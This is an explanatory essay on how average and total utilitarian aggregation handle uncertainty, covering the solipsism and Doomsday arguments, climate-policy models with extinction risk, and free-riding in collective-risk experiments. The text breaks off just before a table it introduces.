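Survival bets are one case of a more general pattern. An agent that maximises expected average welfare gives extra weight to possibilities in which few individuals exist, because a unit of welfare changes the average more there. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* (2021), Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian who is 99% confident that at least 10^50 individuals will eventually have lived, and gives a 1% chance to a universe with only 10^20. The same improvement in welfare matters 10^30 times more in the smaller universe, and still 10^28 times more after allowing for that universe's low probability. This agent should therefore plan almost entirely for a future that it considers very unlikely.

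Tarsney adds that the comparison is more complicated if an agent could do far more good in the larger universe or could influence how large the population becomes. An average utilitarian who is unsure whether insects are sentient, or whether life is common on other planets, would also act mainly on the hypothesis with fewer individuals.

The smallest possible population is one. Solipsism is the hypothesis that only you exist and that you are imagining everyone else. Tarsney considers an average utilitarian called Ava, who gives this hypothesis a probability of one in a billion. She otherwise expects a total population of 10^18, which he considers a conservative estimate once animals count. Ava can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. The table shows how much each choice would raise the average:

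| Choice | Solipsism is false (probability 1 − 10^−9) | Solipsism is true (probability 10^−9) | Expected rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help the others | 10^−12 | 0 | about 10^−12 |
| Help herself | 10^−18 | 1 | about 10^−9 |

If Ava assigns solipsism a probability of one in a billion, she should give her own welfare a billion times as much weight as anyone else's. Helping herself then has a thousand times the expected value of helping the others, even though helping the others almost certainly does a million times more good. She should choose the selfish option as long as she assigns solipsism a probability above about one in a trillion.

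Tarsney argues that it would be overconfident to give solipsism a probability below one in a billion. Because philosophers agree so little about the basic nature of reality, he thinks we should leave at least a 10% chance that our ordinary picture of the world is fundamentally wrong, and give at least a tenth of that to alternatives somebody has already thought of. Solipsism is one of the simpler alternatives, and there are not thousands of others that are equally plausible. These estimates are rough, but his conclusion holds even if they are several hundred times too high.

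Tarsney and Thomas's results for large background populations assume that the agent knows how many animals have lived. If the agent gave even a small probability to a much smaller population, that possibility would dominate its decisions, and more strongly the more animals it otherwise believed had lived. Averaging only over present and future people, or over those alive at each moment, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

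A different way of handling uncertainty could avoid this result. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing the expected total by the expected population, instead of averaging within each outcome first. Ava would then help the others. The average utilitarian in the betting example would also reveal its true 90%, because both bets would have the same denominator. But Tarsney shows that the rule can favour an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose that two states of the world are equally likely:

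- Option A gives one person welfare 10 in the first state, or nine people welfare 20 in the second.
- Option B gives nine people welfare 11 in the first state, or one person welfare 21 in the second.

B has the higher average in both states, but Thomas's rule gives A a value of 19 and B a value of 12.

Another reply, *Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, relies on the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers. If Ava multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of individuals in it, the 10^18 cancels when she takes the average, and she helps the others. SIA would not change the survival bets in the same way. For someone who knows their birth rank, SIA's boost to larger populations cancels SSA's penalty, which leaves the belief at p and the bets at p′.

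### Has any belief changed?

Armstrong concludes that the average utilitarian doesn't fear doom. It puts survival at 90% throughout, and the observer infers a lower figure only by misjudging the agent's values. He also doubts that the Doomsday argument's question has an answer, because under his approach, anthropic decision theory, the probability of being one observer rather than another has no meaning until we know how much the agent cares about the others.

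Some commenters on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* were not persuaded. One accepted Armstrong's explanation of the bets but pointed out that the original argument is about belief. That argument treats your birth rank as evidence, whether you prefer totals or averages. Another objected that a theory of evidence shouldn't depend on morality. Armstrong replied that if several copies of you make the same prediction, you can't score it without deciding whether to add up their errors or average them.

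The first objection seems correct. Armstrong shows that an agent can behave like a believer in the Doomsday argument without being one, but this doesn't show that the believers are wrong. The two effects can also occur together. An average utilitarian who accepted the Doomsday argument would lower its belief in survival from 90% to 47%, and would then bet as if the figure were 8%. Selfish agents who each decide alone allow a cleaner test. If one of them started to bet on its own future as if survival had a probability of 47% instead of 90%, averaging could not explain the change.

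The belief itself has to be justified or rejected on other grounds. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, considers a case in which the chance of an early end is known to be one half. If the end comes early, 100 billion people will ever live; otherwise, 100 quadrillion will. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. The Doomsday argument implies that you should now be almost certain of the early end. Thomas argues that your belief should stay at one half, because people who know where they are in the world should match their beliefs to the known chances, as they do with an ordinary coin toss.

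His view has the awkward implication that, before learning your birth rank, you would have had to be a million times more confident in the larger population than in the smaller one. Thomas accepts this because someone with no idea of their place in history would be in such a strange position that we shouldn't expect familiar answers. He adds that real people already know that any future extinction hasn't happened yet. They therefore know their rank is low enough to fit either hypothesis, and learning the exact number should change little or nothing.

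Nobody knows the objective chance of human extinction, so birth rank might still be evidence about it. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* presents a version of the argument, intended to be closer to Carter's own principles, in which birth rank can shift a person's estimate only within the range of chances they already considered possible. Someone who thought the chance of an early end was between 5% and 15% might move towards 15%, but could not reach 98%.

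Other researchers still defend the original calculation. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that uses everything a person knows, including which observer they turned out to be. It keeps the factor of 1/N, where N is the number of humans who will ever live. The statistician Radford Neal had rejected this factor, partly because of what it implies for unusual people. For example, the last survivor of a global disaster would have to conclude that relatively few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept that conclusion, but reply that a survivor would have so much other evidence about the past that the factor would hardly matter. They describe its effect on very large values of N as mild, although it changes the odds between Bostrom's two hypotheses a thousandfold.

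If Thomas is right, the Doomsday argument gives nobody a reason to abandon the 90% estimate, but the average utilitarian still bets as if the probability were 47%. If Brewer and colleagues are right, selfish and total utilitarian agents should expect an earlier end too.

### An argument from importance

Mogensen also rejects the Doomsday argument, but in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) he defends a variant based on how much influence we have. If we are living in the temporary "time of perils" described earlier, people alive now can affect an enormous future, and nobody born later will have comparable influence. Suppose 10 billion people live during this period. They make up 10% of humanity if 100 billion people ever live, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion do. Under SSA, you are therefore a thousand times more likely to find yourself among them if humanity ends soon, which again raises a 5% prior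 belief in an early end to 98%.

Mogensen thinks this version avoids the flaw in the original. If you know that you are alive here and now, you already know that you were born before everyone who will exist only if humanity survives, so learning your birth rank gives you no new evidence. SIA favors larger populations, which offsets any evidence for an early end from your place in time. But you can know that you are here and now without knowing how important you are compared with later people. Mogensen argues that your importance is therefore further evidence, and that using SIA to offset it as well would count the same consideration twice.

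Thomas's principle would block this argument too if the chance of extinction were known. In Mogensen's example, the same 10 billion people are important whether or not humanity survives. Under the principle, learning that you are one of them is not evidence for either outcome, so your degree of belief in extinction should still equal its known chance.

Mogensen considers two other ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to suppose that the danger never passes, so that later generations are in much the same position as ours. But this is hardly more optimistic, since a constant risk of 15% per century gives humanity a less than even chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000. The other is to conclude that we have much less influence over humanity's survival than we thought, and are therefore not unusually important. Mogensen leans towards this option but isn't sure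 whether reducing extinction risk would then still be a high priority. A total utilitarian who lost most of that influence would also lose most of the reason to pay for mitigation.

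## What do climate models recommend when the aggregation rule changes?

As in the earlier examples, cutting emissions costs people now, while most of the benefit goes to people who will live later, or who might never live if warming led to extinction. Economists have built total and average utilitarian rules into models of the economy and the climate. The rule changes the recommended policy most when warming can affect how many people will ever live.

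### From emissions to welfare

An integrated assessment model combines simple models of the world economy and the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys a percentage of later production. People consume what is left after saving and paying for emission cuts. A welfare function then turns everyone's consumption, now and in the future, into a single number.

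The best-known model of this kind is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus. It calculates the emission cuts that maximize welfare and the carbon price needed to achieve them. Its damage estimate draws on 13 studies of harm to areas such as farming, health and coasts. Damage rises with the square of the temperature increase, and the model has no tipping points. Warming in DICE makes people poorer but does not affect population size.

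### When policy cannot change who exists

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, ran DICE with two welfare functions. Write L_t for the population in period t, c_t for consumption per person, u for the welfare it brings and ρ for the rate at which the model discounts later welfare. The two functions are:

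- total: Σ L_t × u(c_t)/(1 + ρ)^t
- average: Σ u(c_t)/(1 + ρ)^t

The second function adds up the averages of successive periods, like one of Hurka's versions, instead of averaging over everyone who ever lives.

Under the total rule, the best carbon price in 2025 is 85% higher with the United Nations' high population projection than with its low one, but under the average rule it is only 5% higher. A larger population eventually emits more, which matters under both rules. More people also suffer from any given amount of warming, which matters only under the total rule. For a total utilitarian, switching between the two projections affects policy about as much as changing the discount rate between 1.5% and 0.1% a year, a choice climate economists have argued about for decades.

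The gap between 85% and 5% arises because Scovronick and colleagues' average rule gives every period the same weight, apart from discounting, however many people live in it. The gap doesn't measure the disagreement between total and average utilitarians as defined at the start. They would agree here, because climate policy can't change the population in DICE. Scovronick and colleagues confirm in their supplement that dividing discounted total welfare by the discounted population would give the same carbon prices as the total rule.

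The total and average rules rank the population projections differently. If the medium projection scores 100, the high and low projections score 192 and 40 under the total rule, but 99.5 and 100.6 under the average rule. With the low projection instead of the medium one, a total utilitarian world aiming for 2°C would save about $61 billion on emission cuts in 2030, but a total utilitarian would still consider the smaller population much worse. How much worse depends on the critical level. If it were zero, the high and low projections would score 134 and 78 under the total rule. The carbon price would stay the same, because changing the critical level shifts every policy's score by the same amount when the population is fixed.

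### When warming can end humanity

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, built a model in which policy does change who exists. In each year, the probability of extinction is

p = 0.001 + b × (degrees of warming above 1°C)

Warming is measured from pre-industrial times. The first term is a background risk of 0.1% a year, taken from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate economics. The parameter b is the extra annual risk from each further degree. With warming steady at 2°C, humanity's chance of surviving a century is about 90% if b is zero, 82% if b is 10^−3 and 33% if b is 10^−2.

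Méjean and colleagues don't search for the best possible policy. They compare business as usual, which continues past emission trends, with two programmes that limit warming to 3°C and 2°C. They score each one with

W = Σ_T P_T × N_T^(β−1) × Σ_(t≤T) n_t[u(c_t) − u(c̄)]

where u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of c if η is 1. P_T is the probability that generation T is the last, n_t is the size of generation t, and N_T is the number of people who have lived by the end of generation T, counting from the start of the model. Three parameters express the planner's values:

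- **β** sets the value of larger populations. If β is 1, the factor N_T^(β−1) equals 1 and the planner is a total utilitarian. If β is 0, the factor divides by the number of people and the planner is an average utilitarian. Doubling the population at the same positive average welfare doubles the value of the outcome if β is 1, raises it by 41% if β is 0.5 and by 7% if β is 0.1, and adds nothing if β is 0.
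- **η** is inequality aversion. It sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, a further unit is worth half as much to them if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.
- **c̄** is a consumption threshold. For a total utilitarian, a life at this level adds nothing to the value of the world. For other values of β, the critical level also depends on the size and welfare of the rest of the population.

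The function discounts later generations because they may never exist, not merely because they come later. If β is below 1, the function also gives less weight to benefits that arise only in long futures with many people. This is the same effect that led Armstrong's average utilitarian to bet against survival.

### Extinction risk and ordinary damage

To separate the two reasons for cutting emissions, Méjean and colleagues first left out ordinary climate damage. Emission cuts then reduce consumption, and their only benefit is a lower risk of extinction. With β at 1 and η at 2, business as usual ranks above the 3°C programme if b is zero, but the programme ranks higher at every other value of b they tested, from 10^−7 to 10^−2.

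Méjean and colleagues then put the damage back. The 3°C programme now ranks first even if b is zero, meaning that warming has no effect on extinction, and the other choices don't change. Since damage makes a difference only in that case, they call extinction risk the main driver of policy, although their conclusion limits this claim to values of b above 3 × 10^−4.

The test shows that a very small extinction risk is enough to justify the 3°C programme, but ordinary damage also matters because it is enough on its own. For example, with η at 2.5 and b at 10^−6, adding damage to the model changes an average utilitarian's preference from business as usual to the 3°C programme.

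The result also depends on the model's time horizon. Méjean and colleagues ran the model for 10,000 years, by which time humanity has almost certainly died out in every scenario. A shorter run would leave out much of the benefit of survival and could wrongly favour business as usual.

### How the value of population changes the policy

When η is 2.5 and the model includes ordinary damage, the 3°C programme scores highest at low values of b and the 2°C programme at higher ones. This table shows where the choice changes, among the values of b that Méjean and colleagues tested:

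| Rule | Highest b at which the 3°C programme is best | Lowest b at which the 2°C programme is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average (β = 0) | 10^−5 | 10^−4 |
| β = 0.1 | 2 × 10^−6 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| β = 0.5 | 10^−7 | 10^−6 |
| Total (β = 1) | 0 | 10^−7 |

A total utilitarian chooses the 2°C programme at less than a hundredth of the risk at which an average utilitarian would. In theory, a higher β could favour either policy, because it raises the value of both the consumption people give up and the extra generations. In all the numerical results, the effect on the value of the extra generations is larger.

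With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. At b = 10^−7, keeping the world one degree cooler throughout would add about five weeks. If so small a gain can change a total utilitarian's choice, the two programmes must be almost equally good in other respects.

In this model, the average utilitarian also wants humanity to survive, because technical progress makes later generations richer, which raises the average. The model leaves out all animals and everyone who lived before it starts. Adding a background population of the kind Tarsney and Thomas describe could therefore change the average utilitarian's row in the table, but not the total utilitarian's.

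*When opposites attract*, a follow-up by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, compares 250 carbon budgets instead of three policies, which makes the gap between the rules easier to measure. The budgets range from 400 to 5,800 billion tonnes of total carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2250. With η at 3 and b at 10^−7, the best budget for an average utilitarian is 5,000 billion tonnes, which leads to more than 3°C of warming. The best budget for a total utilitarian is under 1,600 billion tonnes, which keeps warming close to 2°C.

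Changing the aggregation rule cuts the budget by more than two thirds in a model where policy affects who exists. Policy doesn't affect who exists in DICE, so replacing total welfare with a true average would change nothing there.

The gap closes again when the risk is larger. If b is between 10^−3 and 10^−2, the smallest budget is best for every combination of values that Méjean and colleagues tested. If b is 0.1, larger budgets become optimal again, because later generations are so unlikely to exist that the planner does better by letting present people consume.

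### When inequality aversion favours stronger policy

Economists usually find that a planner who dislikes inequality should postpone climate policy, because later generations will be richer. The average utilitarian in Méjean and colleagues' first model follows this pattern. At b = 10^−6, the best policy is the 2°C programme if η is 1 or less, the 3°C programme if η is between 1.5 and 2.5, and business as usual if η is 3 or more. But if β is 0.1 instead of 0, the 2°C programme is best again once η reaches 3.

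An example constructed for this reference shows why. Let the threshold c̄ be 1, and suppose that a present person consumes 10 and a future person would consume 100. The present person can give up a tenth of their consumption to help the future person exist. A total utilitarian compares this sacrifice with the whole value of the future life. For an average utilitarian, the future life matters only so far as it is better than the present one. The table shows how many such sacrifices the future life is worth:

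| η | Counting the whole life | Counting only the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44 | 22 |
| 2 | 89 | 8 |
| 3 | 426 | 4 |

When η is high, everyone well above the threshold has almost the same welfare. Losing a tenth of one's consumption then reduces welfare very little compared with the value of being alive, so a planner who values extra lives becomes more willing to give up consumption for them. An average utilitarian becomes less willing, because an extra rich person hardly raises the average.

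Ordinary damage has the opposite effect because it falls mainly on rich future people, whose losses count for less as η rises. A planner who gives some value to population size may therefore want strict policy at low η to prevent damage, weaker policy at intermediate η, and strict policy again at high η to prevent extinction. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), the published version of the follow-up, concludes that people with opposite views on inequality could agree on immediate action. At very low extinction risks, strict average utilitarians with a high η would not join them; their best budget in the conference version was 5,000 billion tonnes.

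### More recent models of extinction risk

Recent work on extinction risk varies the same parts of the welfare function outside climate policy. *The Paradox of Doom* compares the welfare of an individual, a family line and all humanity. For humanity as a whole, it adds up everyone's welfare while the population grows at a rate n a year and faces an extinction risk of M a year. The expected total is finite only if

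(1 − M)(1 + n) < 1

If extinction risk is 0.1% a year and the population grows 0.2% a year, this condition fails, and later periods count for more and more despite the growing chance that humanity has died out. Scovronick and colleagues found a similar effect in DICE, where population growth under the total rule works like a lower discount rate.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what a benevolent planner would pay for research to make advanced AI safer. It sets its equivalent of η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, to 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. As in Jones's model of AI and growth, a risky technology looks more attractive when this number is low. The paper includes values of 1 or below partly because a few people with unusually low risk aversion might make the real decision.

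### Assumed risks and a single planner

None of these models provides evidence about how likely warming is to cause extinction. In *When opposites attract*, Méjean and colleagues describe their values for b as only illustrative because there are no data to estimate them. Warming of around 11°C would make most inhabited areas too hot for the human body to cool itself, but they can't be certain that humans would die out, so they set the upper limit at 0.1. They chose 10^−7 as the lower limit because it is far below the background risk. They acknowledge that many people consider extinction from climate change highly unlikely.

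This matters most for the smallest risks, where the total and average rules disagree. If b is zero, a total and an average utilitarian choose the same programme in the table above. The background risk is just as uncertain. A lower background risk would lengthen humanity's expected future, giving a total utilitarian more to protect, as in Thorstad's model.

Méjean and colleagues also assume that the risk of extinction depends only on temperature, so richer societies are no better at protecting themselves, and that a disaster kills either everyone or nobody. They suggest also modelling disasters that kill only part of the population. Alexandrie and Eden's results suggest that the effect on a total utilitarian's choice would depend on whether the survivors' descendants made up the loss.

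Finally, *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) points out that calculating an optimal policy presumes a planner who knows enough about the climate and the economy. In each of these models, a single planner also decides for the whole world, as the representative person does in Jones's model. Real governments set their own policies, and some may be selfish while others are not. The carbon budget that is best for a total utilitarian world planner is therefore a poor guide for one total utilitarian country if the others won't keep to it.

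## Why do selfish actors who share a risk spend too little?

A government that pays to make a global catastrophe less likely also protects every other country. Economists call this protection a public good because nobody can stop others from benefiting from it, and protecting one country leaves no less protection for the rest. Selfish actors spend too little on public goods because each weighs the full cost of its contribution against only its own share of the benefit.

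### One actor's share of the benefit

Suppose n equal actors share a risk, and one of them can pay c for a measure worth B to the group. Each actor gains B/n, whoever pays. The group gains if B > c, but a selfish actor pays only if B/n > c. With a hundred actors, a selfish actor will pay for the measure alone only if its value to the group is more than a hundred times its cost.

In the ten-state example, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% was worth 1 unit to each state and cost 3, so a selfish state refused. Now suppose that every state has the same option, and that each payment removes another percentage point. If all ten pay, the disaster cannot happen and each state ends up with 200 − 3 = 197. If none pays, each expects 190. They would all prefer to pay together, but each does better by holding back:

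| | The other nine pay | Nobody else pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This state pays | 197 | 188 |
| This state does not pay | 199 | 190 |

Keeping the money is 2 units better in both columns, so ten selfish states all keep it and end up with 190 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Preparation often avoids this problem because the payer can keep the benefit. In the same example, food stores for all ten states cost 3 units and were worth 1 unit to each state. If a selfish state can buy stores for only its own citizens at a tenth of the price, it will spend 0.3 units to gain 1. Once it has them, it would lose 90 units in the disaster instead of 100, so it is slightly less willing to pay for mitigation. Selfish states that decide separately therefore tend to prepare for a disaster that they could have prevented more cheaply together.

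### Jones's selfish people, deciding separately

Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP a year for a 1% risk of extinction is what selfish people would choose to spend jointly, for example by voting on a tax that everyone had to pay.

In Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile, a product of three numbers has to exceed 1. The product is 3 in his baseline case, or about 4.2 without his simplifying approximation. A calculation made for this reference applies the test to selfish actors who decide in separate countries. If the population is divided into n equal countries, one country's spending has only 1/n of the effect on the risk but costs each of its citizens the same amount. The product for a country acting alone is therefore 3/n, or about 4.2/n without the approximation.

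The product falls below 1 at four countries with the approximation and at five without it. Once it does, no country has a reason to spend its first dollar. If some countries spent anyway, the others would have even less reason to, because in this model each further dollar removes less risk than the one before.

We can also find how much the countries would spend when there are fewer of them. If s is the share of GDP that each country spends, none of them wants to change its spending when

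e^(6.93s) = (4.23/n)(1 − s)²

The left side grows as spending uses up the easiest reductions in risk. The right side is the country's stake, which shrinks as its people give up more consumption. Solving for s gives:

| Countries | Product for each | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.88% |
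| 4 | 1.06 | 0.6 | 0.98% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0 | 1% |

People in the last row have the same income, face the same danger and value their lives as highly as people in the first row. They would all be better off if every country spent 15.8%.

Countries of unequal size share the burden unequally. If one country has half the population and ten small ones have 5% each, the large country spends about 13% of its GDP and the small ones spend nothing. The risk falls to about 0.82% for all of them.

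Jones used American incomes and assumed that spending one year's GDP would halve the removable risk. If American GDP alone could do that, the United States would pass the test by itself and should spend 15.8% of GDP even if no other country helped. The calculation therefore does not predict that a world of five or more countries will spend nothing. Free-riding matters most when a measure costs more than any single country would gain from it.

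On Chevalier's figures, asteroid defence saved American lives cheaply enough for a selfish United States to pay for it alone, so free-riding is not an obvious explanation for the low spending on it.

A private company can have an even smaller stake in the risk than a country. Jones notes that AI laboratories' decisions have huge effects on everyone else, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs (the chips that AI systems run on) and spend the revenue on safety research.

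### When missing a target brings the loss

In the ten-state example, every payment bought the same amount of safety. Some dangers instead have a threshold, and contributions achieve little until their total reaches it. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* contrasts the usual public goods game, in which benefits rise in proportion to contributions, with a "collective-risk" game, in which players may lose what they have if their combined contributions fall short of a target.

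Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard game for studying this problem in 2008. Six players each receive 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a joint account and never gets this money back. If the account reaches 120 euros, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they face a probability known in advance, such as 90%, of losing it all.

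Suppose that the other five players will each contribute 20 euros. A sixth player who also contributes 20 keeps the other 20 for certain. A sixth player who contributes nothing causes the group to miss the target, and has a 10% chance of keeping 40 euros, which is worth 4. Even a completely selfish player should therefore contribute. More generally, let E be each player's money, t an equal share of the target and p the probability of loss after a failure. If the others pay their shares, a selfish, risk-neutral player pays too if

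E − t > (1 − p)E, or pE > t

The number of players does not appear in this condition because each player's payment decides whether the group succeeds, so everything the player owns depends on it. In the linear case, a country received only 1/n of the benefit from its payment.

In Milinski's game, the condition holds if p is above 50%. The threshold is higher when groups must contribute a larger share of what they receive. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment about a fictional flood in which groups must contribute 6 of every 10 tokens they receive. If a group that misses this target loses its remaining tokens with probability p, equal contributions are in a selfish player's interest only if p is above 60%.

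Everyone contributing 20 euros is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can put in at most 40 euros, and this money is wasted if the other five give nothing. Selfish players can thus end up with 20 euros each or with an expected 4 euros each, depending on what they think the others will do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models play the same game, and one version of the instructions tells them that only their own cash payoff matters. Even if a model fully accepts this goal, its best contribution still depends on what the other five players will do.

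Some players can free-ride even in a group that succeeds because, as *Cooperation in the face of disaster* points out, contributions can meet the target exactly without being fair. For example, four players might pay 30 euros each while the other two pay nothing and keep all 40 of theirs. The four keep only 10 euros each, but that is still more than the 4 euros any of them could expect to keep by not paying.

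### How often do groups reach a known target?

*Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Milinski's original experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, and fewer did at lower risks. At 90%, the other half failed even though success was in every player's interest.

Groups did better in a more recent experiment by Luo and colleagues, who ran the game in Bonn with 312 people, mostly students. Groups that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, instead of facing a 90% chance of losing it all. In the basic version, 15 of the 17 groups reached the target.

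Luo and colleagues suspected that other worries, such as wars or economic crises, would make people more cautious about contributing. To test this, they ran a second version in which players also faced a 20% chance of losing everything whether or not their group succeeded. Again, 15 of 17 groups reached the target. A third version raised the remaining money by a quarter to make up for the extra risk, and 17 of 18 groups reached the target. This fits the selfish calculation for risk-neutral players, because the extra risk lowers the value of success and failure by the same proportion. But with so few groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

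When the chance of loss is 50%, a selfish, risk-neutral player has no preference between contributing 20 of 40 and gambling with all 40. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with 460 people in groups of four. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 in each round, 91% of the groups succeeded. The players need not have been altruistic, because a selfish person who dislikes risk would also prefer a certain 20 to an even chance of 40 or nothing.

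Other participants wrote simple rules for a program that played for them, and could not change those rules during the game. With five possible contributions, these groups succeeded significantly less often than groups whose members played directly. With only three possible contributions (0, 2 or 4), they contributed more than the groups without programs but were no more likely to succeed. In the first of two games they contributed almost 92 on average, although 80 would have been enough. Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecision, since people who could not adjust their contributions during the game often missed the target or contributed too much.

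Even when a group knows its target, its members need some way to agree on who pays. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, a computer made three players in each group contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. The groups then roughly kept to this pattern, with the players who were now richer giving much less. Groups succeeded far more often when players could make non-binding announcements of what they planned to give. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) explain in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference.

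### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A threshold helps selfish players cooperate only if they know roughly where it is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten who bought poker chips towards a joint target. When players knew the target was exactly 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, no group did. Narrowing the range to 135–165 or 140–160 made no difference, but 40% of groups succeeded when it was 145–155.

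Hurlstone and colleagues used the six-player game with $40 each, but a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money for certain. In one version, the threshold was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 240. Each extra dollar then reduces the chance of disaster by about 1/240, however much the group has already contributed. No single payment decides the outcome, and each player again gets only part of the benefit of their own contribution.

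If the group has contributed Q in total and one player has contributed q, that player expects to keep about

(40 − q)(0.1 + 0.9Q/240)

A selfish player raises q until the added chance of safety is no longer worth the money. In equilibrium, the six players contribute about $11 in total, whereas they would contribute about $107 if they chose jointly. But when the threshold is known to be $120, contributing a total of $120 is both the best joint choice and an equilibrium for selfish players.

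When the threshold was uncertain, real groups contributed $101 on average, nearly nine times the amount this calculation predicts for selfish players and close to the best joint amount. When groups knew the threshold was $120, they contributed $119 on average. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached $120, compared with three of the ten that were unsure.

That difference is weaker evidence of free-riding than it looks, because even a group that chose perfectly for its members would contribute only about $107 under uncertainty, short of $120, and would avoid disaster just 44% of the time. Uncertainty makes safety more expensive and also weakens the incentive to share its cost. Contributions fell over the ten rounds when the threshold was uncertain but not when it was known, which is stronger evidence of free-riding.

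Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups an early warning halfway through the game that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 had little effect, with four of ten groups reaching $120. When the range was narrowed to $108–132, seven of ten did, compared with three without a warning. That difference was not statistically significant, but average contributions rose clearly in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups given the $108–132 range reached $132, the amount that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost just $22 per player.

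### When the loss falls on someone else

In all these games, the players themselves suffer if they fail. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet et al., 2013) describes an experiment that varied who benefits from success and when. Each player again had 40 euros and the group needed 120 euros in total, but players kept their leftover money even if the group failed. A failed group had a 90% chance of losing an additional 45 euros per player. Some groups would receive this money the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set of groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, whose climate benefits would come decades later and go mostly to other people.

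Selfish players have good reason to cooperate if they will receive the money themselves. If everyone contributes 20 euros, each ends up with 20 + 45 = 65 euros. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 euros and has a 10% chance of another 45, for an expected 44.5. If the 45 euros goes to trees instead, a selfish player gets 20 euros from cooperating and 40 from refusing. The equilibrium in which selfish players contribute disappears, and they would not want even a binding agreement to contribute.

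Seven in ten groups reached the target when the money would be paid out the next day. None of the 11 groups did when it would be spent on planting trees, though one came within 4 euros. Delaying the payout by seven weeks reduced cooperation much less than spending it on trees did, so delay alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the comparison in Australia with 180 people (*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, 2020). Nine of ten groups succeeded when the players would receive the money, and two of ten when it would pay for trees. In a third version, the money would again pay for trees, but players read short texts about their own mortality, the helplessness of future generations, and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. Seven of ten groups succeeded in this version.

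The texts told players that they had a responsibility to future generations, so some may have contributed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Selfishness also doesn't fully explain the low success rate without the texts. A group that succeeded gave up $120 to have $270 spent on trees, and someone who cared a lot about future people might still doubt that the trees would help them much. Groups that had not read the texts contributed $77 on average, while purely selfish players would have given nothing.

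### Deciding by vote

A binding vote can remove free-riding among people who share a risk. If the ten states vote on whether all of them must pay 3 units, each compares 197 if the vote passes with 190 if it fails, so even a completely selfish state votes in favour.

Voting does not protect people who cannot vote if the voters are selfish. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Cooperating with the future*, using a series of five-person groups called generations. The first generation has a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise, all later generations get nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Restraint does not benefit the current players, so selfish people should take 20 each, and should vote to do so if the group decides by vote.

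Most participants were not that selfish. When they chose individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Yet only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation had refilled, and none lasted to the fourth generation. When each generation voted instead, with every member taking the median of the five proposals, all 20 pools survived for as long as their games continued.

Much of this change follows from how many restrained people a group needs. A group of five needs all its members to be restrained when everyone chooses freely, but only three to win a vote. If 68% of people take their fair share of 10 and the rest take 20, a randomly chosen group has a 15% chance of containing five restrained members and an 81% chance of containing at least three. Voting also raised the restrained share to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear that others would take more.

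The vote had to bind everyone to work. When it bound only three of the five members and the other two could take what they liked, cooperation largely collapsed. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations with full voting and 1.5% with partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that bound only some countries.

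*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Generations refilled the pool 16.7% of the time without voting and 87.5% with it. When participants knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50, they refilled it 23.1% of the time without voting and 84.6% with it, so voting worked almost as well when the exact limit was unknown.

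Balmford and colleagues then regrouped the participants' decisions at random in simulations, to separate the effect of counting votes from the effect on what people chose. The table shows how often a generation refilled the pool:

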